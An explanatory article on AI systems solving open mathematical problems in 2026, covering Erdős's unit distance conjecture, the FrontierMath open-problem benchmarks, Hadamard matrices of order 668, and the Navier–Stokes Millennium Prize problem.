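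Companies were working through the list too. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked open and found solutions to 13. Quanta Magazine counts four of these as new and nine as already in the literature, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts five and eight. The survey warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include old solutions and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

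Mathematicians were not very impressed with that winter's solutions. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, said the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as a middling or easy Olympiad problem. In April Bloom published a list of his "Top 10 Erdős Problems" to counter the impression that all of Erdős's questions were trivial and that nobody had tried them. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and it solved one of them a month later.

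### The unit distance conjecture

If we place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbors and each pair contains two points.

In 1946 Erdős did better with the same grid by changing its scale. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside has 12 others at distance 5. Four of them lie along its own row and column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1 and there are about 6n pairs. The distance √325 is better still, with 24 partners for each point and about 12n pairs. Larger grids allow better choices, and the number of pairs grows like

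n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In exact terms, for every fixed ε > 0, however small, the largest possible number of pairs is below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

Nobody came close to proving this. The best upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). But most experts believed the conjecture, and mathematicians had found some evidence for it by showing that a version holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later raised this to $500.

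On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics, and had been running it on a collection of Erdős problems.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the grid becomes a number system, the Gaussian integers, in which some ordinary primes split into factors. For instance, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1, so adding it to any point moves that point a distance of 1. For each further prime that splits, we can again choose which factor to divide by the other, which gives more moves of length 1. In effect, Erdős kept the number system fixed and used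 more and more primes.

The model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only the prime 101. It uses a sequence of number systems whose size is measured by a number f, and in each of them 101 splits into f pairs of factors. The elements of each system form a lattice, a kind of grid, in a space with f complex dimensions. The proof then goes as follows.

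1. The f pairs of factors can be combined in exponentially many ways, which yields a large supply of elements whose absolute value is 1 in every one of the f dimensions.
2. Larger number systems also have costs. Some of the combinations are lost because factorization is less well behaved, and the lattice can become sparser. Theorems from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich guarantee a sequence of systems in which these costs stay under control.
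3. Take all the lattice points inside a suitable bounded region. There are at most A^f of them, for some fixed number A. The number of unit distances per point is at least about B^f, for some fixed B greater than 1.
4. Keep only one of the f complex coordinates. The points now lie in an ordinary plane, and because the moves have length 1 in every coordinate, the unit distances survive.

Since n is at most A^f, B^f is at least n^(log B / log A). This exponent doesn't depend on f, so it doesn't shrink as n grows, and the conjecture had ruled this out.

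The simplified version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved it to about 0.014. Even with that δ, n has to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹ before the guaranteed number of partners per point doubles. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a gap remains between Sawin's exponent of 1.014 and the old upper limit of 4/3. The maximum number of unit distances is therefore still unknown, even though Erdős's conjecture is settled.

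OpenAI staff had asked Litt to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote the simplified version, in which the complete proof takes only a few pages. There are also two independent formal proofs in Lean, one of 14,831 lines, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), and another of roughly 33,000. Both assume the same two published results, so those still rely on the proofs in the older literature.

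### Why this result ranked above the earlier ones

Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this one, so the solution can't be put down to neglect of the problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation if a human had written it. He added, "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Litt considered it the first result an AI had produced on its own that was exciting in itself, and not only as a sign of what might come.

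The same mathematicians asked why people had missed it. Bloom writes in Alon and colleagues that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős always said was true, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. Few people would have met all four conditions. Sawin adds a more technical reason. If we replace the Gaussian integers with any other single number system and proceed as Erdős did, we get essentially the same bound as before, so nothing suggests that a whole sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample along these lines and failed. He considered letting the systems grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

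Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. After one more very general hint, he thinks, an expert would think of using other number systems unaided. A third hint, to try a sequence of ever larger systems while keeping the primes small, would bring substantial further progress. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short. His measure is still informal, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But Melanie Matchett Wood makes a similar judgment. She believes that the experts who digested the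 proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, though nobody had a reason to do so without the AI's proof.

Bloom asked whether mathematicians had learned anything about the problem from the proof, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory matters much more to such questions than they had suspected, but it introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

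### Why the problems suited AI, and what a count leaves out

Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics. Many take only a sentence or two to state, and Bloom had collected them all in one place. They range from very easy to very hard, so even a weak system would probably solve something. Discussing the early results in Wong, *The Edge of Mathematics*, an interview from February 2026, Tao said that mathematicians really want to solve a small core of the problems, and that AI was good at going through the long tail of obscure ones and solving the easiest. A person is unlikely to work through a thousand problems to find the few that are easy to solve. Litt sees this as a vast expansion of the attention that open problems receive.

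This variety also makes it hard to interpret a total. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski reviewed the nine in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously solved four. Of the other three, one was Problem 741, with its several kinds of density. In another, the system had settled two of the three parts, and in the last, only a variant of the question.

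Totals for the whole list have the same weakness on a larger scale. On 31 October 2025, 420 of its 1,105 problems were not marked open. Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that by 17 October 2026 the list had 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved. That is an increase of 156, or about 13 a month, more than twice the rate before September 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some problems may have joined the list already solved. The increase includes work by people as well as by AI. The unit distance conjecture adds one to it, and so does a forgotten question that needed a small change to a well-known argument.

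Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved were of the second kind. He names two others, numbers 146 and 183, that were famous in their fields, as the unit distance conjecture was. Epoch AI reports his estimate that before August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as interesting and difficult as those he chose for the benchmark. Those few show more about how far AI has advanced mathematics than all the rest.

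### Whether good problems can run out

Bloom had wanted people to clear away the obscure problems, but Tao worries about using up the good ones. Tao (2026) wrote in September that mathematicians' stock of fruitful open problems "is now being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He granted that anyone can make up endless problems, for example by asking for an absurdly distant digit of π, but said that most of these are too easy or too hard to learn anything from, or have no connection to other questions. He compared the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean.

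Failed attempts to solve a problem often produce useful mathematics, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. A problem closely related to the unit distance problem is to find how few different distances n points can have. Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved it with new tools, which then led to solutions of many further problems. Mathematicians would have had less reason to develop those tools if a machine had already settled the question another way. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medalist, fears that AI could cut off whole fields this way before they develop. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* collects his remarks and an earlier post in which Tao suggested that some classes of problems may need to be put off-limits to automated solvers.

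Tao also worries about where new problems will come from. He writes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. This adds to the pressure toward secrecy that Auffinger described. Alon has given up on Erdős problems, saying "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them.

In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation, and that there is no limit to how many problems there are or how hard they can be. The frontier will therefore always keep expanding. Mathematics is unlikely to run out of hard problems, but people may not find *fruitful* ones as fast as AI solves them.

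The unit distance case gives some reason for optimism. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove a false statement, and the disproof gave them new questions, such as what the true exponent is and where else these number systems might help. These questions arose because people took the trouble to understand the proof. Bloom's list is less reassuring than it looks. The number of open problems on it fell by only about 40 in the year to October 2026 because contributors kept adding to it, but they were mostly cataloging questions from decades-old papers, and Erdős can no longer pose new ones.

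## Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

Anyone can try AI on the problems on Bloom's website without reporting the attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Tao's complaint about the resulting evidence, from a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without a record of the failures, nobody can work out what fraction of the attempted problems AI has solved.

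Epoch AI has built two benchmarks that fix the list of unsolved problems in advance. Nobody knew the answers, so it couldn't write an answer key. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, it chose only problems whose solution is something a program can test, such as a polynomial or a grid of numbers. In FrontierMath Erdős, the solution is a formal proof, which Lean can check.

### Choosing and ranking the problems

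FrontierMath: Open Problems began in early 2026 with a pilot of 14 problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and grew to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board decides which are significant enough. The board consists of Bloom, Daniel Litt, and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Even the least significant problems should be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams should have worked on them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers by who would care about a solution.

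| Tier | Who would take an interest | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Some specialists, though no large research program gives it priority | Colorings that avoid certain groups of triangles |
| Solid result | Strong researchers in the area, but few people outside it | Surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | Most people in a broad field such as number theory | A polynomial whose roots have a rare kind of symmetry, called M23 |
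| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians | A method for telling whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

Contributors to the pilot also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving each problem. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, though the contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

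The rankings are useful because mathematicians make them before anyone has a solution, when nobody can call a problem easy in hindsight. The first problem solved was a "moderately interesting" one about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Barreto and Price, the hobbyists who had worked on Erdős problems, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve it, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve it too. On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem did not meet the minimum standard. That decision may well be right, but if the judges keep downgrading problems after AI solves them, the advance rankings lose their purpose.

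### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Here is one of order 4, meaning that it has four rows and four columns:

```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

We compare two rows by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The second and third rows give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, as required, and every other pair also gives 0.

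Apart from orders 1 and 2, the order n of a Hadamard matrix has to be a multiple of 4. We can flip the signs of whole columns until the first row is all pluses, and then every other row must have n/2 pluses. If the second and third rows share *a* pluses, they also share *a* minuses, so they agree in 2*a* places. This must be half of n, so n = 4*a*. Mathematicians have long conjectured that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 668 was the smallest order without a known example for about twenty years.

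A program can check a proposed Hadamard matrix of order 668 however it was found. It checks that every entry is +1 or −1 and that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows has a dot product of zero. This takes about 150 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, a number with about 134,000 digits, so no computer could try them all.

On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced Hadamard matrices for order 668 and the other eleven open orders below 2000. He credited two human collaborators and Claude. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes checking the claim by phone while waiting in line.

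The announcement did not explain how the team had found the matrices, which Nechita considered the only convincing criticism of it. Egan and colleagues tried to infer the method from the matrices themselves. Apart from a border four entries wide, the matrix of order 668 is built from four sequences of 166 signs, which repeat in shifted form from row to row. Those 664 signs still allow about 10²⁰⁰ combinations. For five of the other orders, the sequences have such unusual statistical properties that the team that found them had probably searched only sequences with those properties. Egan and colleagues found no sign of such a restriction at order 668.

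A checking program also cannot determine who deserves the credit. On 11 August Epoch AI credited humans with solving the M23 problem because one of the authors said there was no sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve on its own. A reference in *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026) shows that the Hadamard problem provisionally had this label by then.

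### Testing a general method

Some problems require a method that works for every whole number, and no program can check infinitely many cases. One problem in the pilot is to color the line between every pair of 4n − 2 points red or blue, so that no n − 1 red triangles share the same side and no n blue triangles share the same side.

For n = 2, this means coloring the lines between six points so that there is no red triangle and no two blue triangles share a side. We can split the points into two groups of three, then color the lines within each group blue and the lines between the groups red. A red triangle would need points from three different groups, and there are only two. The only blue triangles are the two groups, which share no side.

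To test a general method, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm that takes a number and returns a construction. A checking program, the verifier, runs the algorithm on numbers that are too large for a search and have no known construction. At n = 50, the coloring problem has 198 points and 19,503 lines, and the number of possible colorings has almost 6,000 digits. The verifier can still easily check one coloring by counting, for each line, the points that complete a triangle of the same color, which takes fewer than four million tests in all.

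An algorithm that passes on several such numbers probably works in general, but passing doesn't prove it does. Verifiers can also be faulty. On 31 July Epoch AI withdrew the knot problem (its example of a breakthrough) and a problem about surfaces because their verifiers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

### What a checkable answer leaves out

Epoch AI would ideally have used a random sample of all unsolved problems. But the benchmark's problems must have checkable answers, so it over-represents combinatorics and number theory and may miss theory building, which is the development of new concepts and general frameworks.

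It also leaves out most ordinary theorems. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. In commentary published by Epoch AI, Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The benchmark's format could accommodate a disproof of the hypothesis but not a proof.

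For the same reason, some of the problems may have no acceptable solution. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of them have none, so even a perfect solver might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50. Litt concludes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". He also expects the format to miss "vast swathes of mathematical activity".

Bloom thinks that solving every problem would put AI at or beyond the frontier of research in many areas, but only for a certain type of question. He advises reading the solutions as well as the scorecard, and asking whether the methods are new and whether they help with other problems. At the time, AI had progressed by using existing techniques, often in unexpected combinations, and he wanted to know whether it could invent new ones. A verifier can't show this, because it would accept the same grid of signs whether it came from a new theory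 or a lucky search.

The benchmark also provides only some of the missing information about how often attempts succeed. The list of problems is public, but people can attempt them with any budget and any amount of help. In June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to the verifiers. Buyers must report any success, but Epoch AI does not mention a requirement to report failures.

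### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. A system can solve a problem by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a problem can be solved even if its conjecture is false. Bloom chose the problems from the 652 then open on his website. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

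The benchmark has 68 formal statements. Fifty came from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original questions. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The model can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but has no internet access or human help.

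The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Because the failures are on record, we can also estimate that a solution costs about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

The budget rule excluded the most historic result from the score. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier constructions had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as we like, so the conjecture is false. The solution cost $405 and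 was possible only because Epoch AI did not yet know the model's prices and had accidentally let it overspend.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five solved problems at a cost of more than $220,000. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems. The 3% is therefore an average over a few problems that the model can solve reliably and many that it apparently can't solve at anything like this cost.

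These repeated attempts also make it more likely that the models really differ in ability. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems every time, while each of the other models failed on both. The score alone, two against zero, could easily be luck, since a model with a 3% chance on every problem would score zero about one time in eight.

A model with mathematical ability can still score low, because it may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The original proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, one formalization of it took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

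*FrontierMath Erdős* records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of proofs. The 25% is not comparable with the 3% from September because it includes solutions by anyone, with any amount of computing and human help.

### Open problems of very different difficulty

Who picks the problems can matter more than which model attempts them. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them on a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 at $200 per conjecture, but scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős with a larger budget.

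The conjectures in OEIS Open were open in the same sense as Bloom's 68, but an AI model had selected them partly because they were not famous. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the underlying sequence. Adamczewski thinks most had probably received little attention. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 9%, which places the release between the two benchmarks.

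HorizonMath, which has about 100 problems, accepts some formulas if they match a known numerical value to high precision. Adamczewski points out that it therefore needs a language model to reject formulas that simply have the number written into them. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) introduces a benchmark for algebraic combinatorics. Two of its problems were solved while the paper was in preparation.

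### When the problems run out

When a school-level benchmark becomes too easy, its developers can write harder questions. Adding to a benchmark of open problems is more difficult, because someone has to find questions that other mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer. Contributors who respond to the call for problems on 3Blue1Brown are also asked for each problem's history, an exact prompt, and a verifier with test cases, and Epoch AI pays for this work.

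Epoch AI retires solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems and gives individual systems no percentage score, because later models could look up the published solutions. For FrontierMath Erdős, it plans to exclude problems solved before a new model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This protects against memorized answers but discards earlier models' successes. On the 51 problems still unsolved in late October, GPT-6 Astra's September score would be zero. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder, so scores could fall even as models improve.

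A solved open problem, unlike a solved exam question, adds to mathematics. While studying the twelve new Hadamard matrices, Egan and colleagues constructed others at sixteen more orders. They list 95 orders up to 10,000 that still have no known example, the smallest being 2396. Epoch AI could replace 668 with 2396 and use almost the same verifier. But mathematicians knew 668 was hard because they had failed for decades to find a matrix of that order. They have no such record with 2396, so it would be harder to tell how much a solution meant.

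## Navier–Stokes: a prize problem solved as it was written

Epoch AI's benchmarks of open problems use a program to decide whether a solution counts, whereas the private foundation behind the best-known prizes in mathematics, the Clay Mathematics Institute, waits at least two years before it decides. The financier Landon T. Clay founded the institute in 1998 with the mathematician Arthur Jaffe. On 24 May 2000, in Paris, the institute announced seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each.

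The oldest Millennium Prize problem is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which is about the distribution of the prime numbers. AI proved it in November 2026, and it is the subject of the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The youngest, P versus NP, dates from 1971 and asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The Poincaré and Hodge conjectures are about shapes, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about fractions that solve certain cubic equations, and the Yang–Mills problem is about the theory behind particle physics. The remaining problem, Navier–Stokes, is about the motion of fluids.

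According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the prizes were meant to show the public that mathematics is full of important unsolved problems, to emphasize the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognize achievements of historic magnitude. Only the third purpose requires a solution, because a problem can interest the public and occupy mathematicians while it is still open.

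### How the institute awards a prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute's board approved in September 2018, sets four conditions for a solution. It must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet the institute accepts. At least two years must pass after publication. Mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, and it must satisfactorily answer the questions in the problem's official description.

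The institute takes no submissions for its prizes because it says a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable". To judge whether mathematicians have accepted a solution, it may look at the articles and books about it, the conferences that discuss it and the awards it has won. If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. The committee's deliberations normally stay secret for fifty years.

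This procedure tests more than correctness, because general acceptance is a rough proxy for whether mathematicians have absorbed a result. Lean can confirm a proof that no person has read, but such a proof would probably inspire few books or conference talks.

To qualify, a paper must still address the specific questions in the official description, not just a closely related scientific question. Under an earlier version of the rules, the institute's advisers could recommend a prize for work that fully resolved a problem without exactly matching its wording.

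Under the rules, the institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published. It may mention those people in the citation or give them a share of the prize, but the rules don't specify how large their contribution must be. If the institute can't decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing.

### Perelman, Hamilton and the Poincaré conjecture

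The institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. Any loop on the surface of a ball can slide and shrink to a point, but on a doughnut, a loop that goes through the hole gets stuck. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the same test identifies the three-dimensional counterpart of a sphere.

In 1982, the American mathematician Richard Hamilton proposed approaching the question with the Ricci flow, a method that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through metal. If every space that passes the loop test eventually became round, the conjecture would follow. But parts of a space could pinch off before that happened, and Hamilton couldn't control every kind of pinch. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman showed how in papers he posted online starting in November 2002.

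Perelman never sent the papers to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years working through them and writing out the details, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, more than seven years after he posted the first one, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The current rules still allow for unusual publication, since the institute can relax its conditions if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is probably correct.

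Perelman turned the money down. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own, had received no share. Perelman had removed the obstacle that stopped Hamilton's method from working.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

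∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side adds the effects of internal friction from viscosity (νΔu), pressure (−∇p) and any outside force (f), such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible.

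The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

A much simpler equation shows how blowup can happen. Suppose a quantity y changes at the rate y² − y, where y² makes growth feed on itself and −y acts like friction. If y starts at ½, the friction term is larger and y decays toward zero, but if it starts at 2, the growth term is larger and y becomes infinite at about time 0.69. In a fluid, the term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion while viscosity spreads it out.

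*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the problem, summarizes what mathematicians already knew. Two-dimensional flows always stay smooth. With no outside force, three-dimensional flows stay smooth if they start gently enough, and every flow that starts smooth stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether a vigorous three-dimensional flow could blow up later.

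### Four ways to win

Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, asked for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force allowed | For some start and some force, no flow stays smooth forever |
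| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force allowed | The same as C |

The four statements also have technical conditions. For instance, in A and C the energy of the flow must stay bounded, and the starting velocity and any force must fade quickly at great distances.

Fefferman offered this choice to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while "retaining the heart of the problem". It made the task easier for both sides, because those trying to prove that flows stay smooth could ignore outside forces, and those trying to prove a breakdown could include them. In an informal one-line version, the Clay Mathematics Institute asked only for a proof that solutions exist.

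C allows a force but doesn't require one, so a blowup would prove C with or without a force. It would also disprove A if it happened without a force, but would otherwise leave A open.

A simpler equation shows how A and C could both be true. If y grows at the rate y⁴ sin²(πy), which is zero whenever y is a whole number, then y can never get past the next whole number, so it never blows up. Adding a constant push of 1 to the rate carries y past every whole number, and y crosses the gap from n to n + 1 in less than 1/n² units of time. If y starts at 1, the crossing times add up to less than 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64, so y becomes infinite within that time. A fluid might likewise have blown up only when pushed in the right way.

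### OpenAI's solution

In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported on new results that seemed to make AI look less promising for problems of this kind. On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof of C and D.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumor on 1 September that two Millennium Problems had fallen. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, it assigned some groups of agents to prove statements A and B and others to prove C and D. It also gave the agents easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem, with no outside force acting on the fluid, in roughly 50 hours. In his problem description, Fefferman also calls the Euler questions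 very important, but they carry no prize.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal proof in Lean.

OpenAI's staff contributed by deciding where to concentrate the effort and by using the company's coding tool, Codex, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to others. One of the researchers compared this role to a bumblebee's, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

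The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens of output. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens for the whole effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI executives spoke only of "millions of dollars".

### How the forced blowup works

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a vortex whose core spirals inward and becomes narrower and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its length like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, so it changes like

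τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

The last exponent is positive, so the core's energy shrinks to zero while its speed becomes infinite. If h = 0.005, for example, then when the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the core becomes 1,000 times narrower and about 930 times shorter. The fluid in it moves about 1,070 times faster, but the core's energy falls to about 1/810 of its earlier value.

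A flow that blows up is easy to write down if the force can be anything. We can put any flow of constant density into the equations and call whatever is left over the outside force. But that force usually blows up too, and statement C allows only a force that stays smooth. Most of the 166-page proof is about keeping the force smooth.

1. Inside the core, the main terms of the equations balance.
2. In a ring-shaped region around the core, where the vortex joins the slower fluid outside, they don't balance. The force needed to make up the difference would become infinite.
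3. The proof therefore adds ripples in this region. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from the surrounding flow until viscosity damps it. The ripples carry momentum from place to place, and this cancels the infinite part of the leftover.
4. Further corrections remove the remaining errors, and the flow can then be cut off smoothly at a distance from the core.

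The result matches C closely. The fluid starts at rest, and the force is smooth and acts only in a bounded region for a limited time. C requires that no solution stays smooth forever, and the proof constructs one flow that blows up. That is enough, because two smooth flows with the same start and the same force must agree for as long as both last, so any other solution must blow up too.

### The proof without a force

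On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Hadamard matrices, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. The flow starts from a smooth velocity that is zero outside a bounded region. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) reports their statement that Claude found the proof under their guidance. The proof also has a Lean version.

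With no force to absorb the leftover, the flow has to satisfy the equations exactly. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Similarly, we can prove that 2 has a square root close to 1.414 by checking that 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more.

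The prize didn't require the unforced proof, since a proof of C was already enough under the official description, but the unforced proof added a lot to mathematics. It disproved A, which OpenAI's result had left open, and so ruled out the possibility that only a carefully designed push can make a fluid blow up. Most people who ask whether the equations can break down are probably thinking of the unforced case, in which somebody sets a fluid moving and then leaves it alone.

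OpenAI's solution was still legitimate. Fefferman had openly listed C as an option, and a smooth force that produces infinite speed is a surprising find. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts widely expected blowup to be possible both with and without a force. Fefferman's description required only the weaker of these results, blowup with a force.

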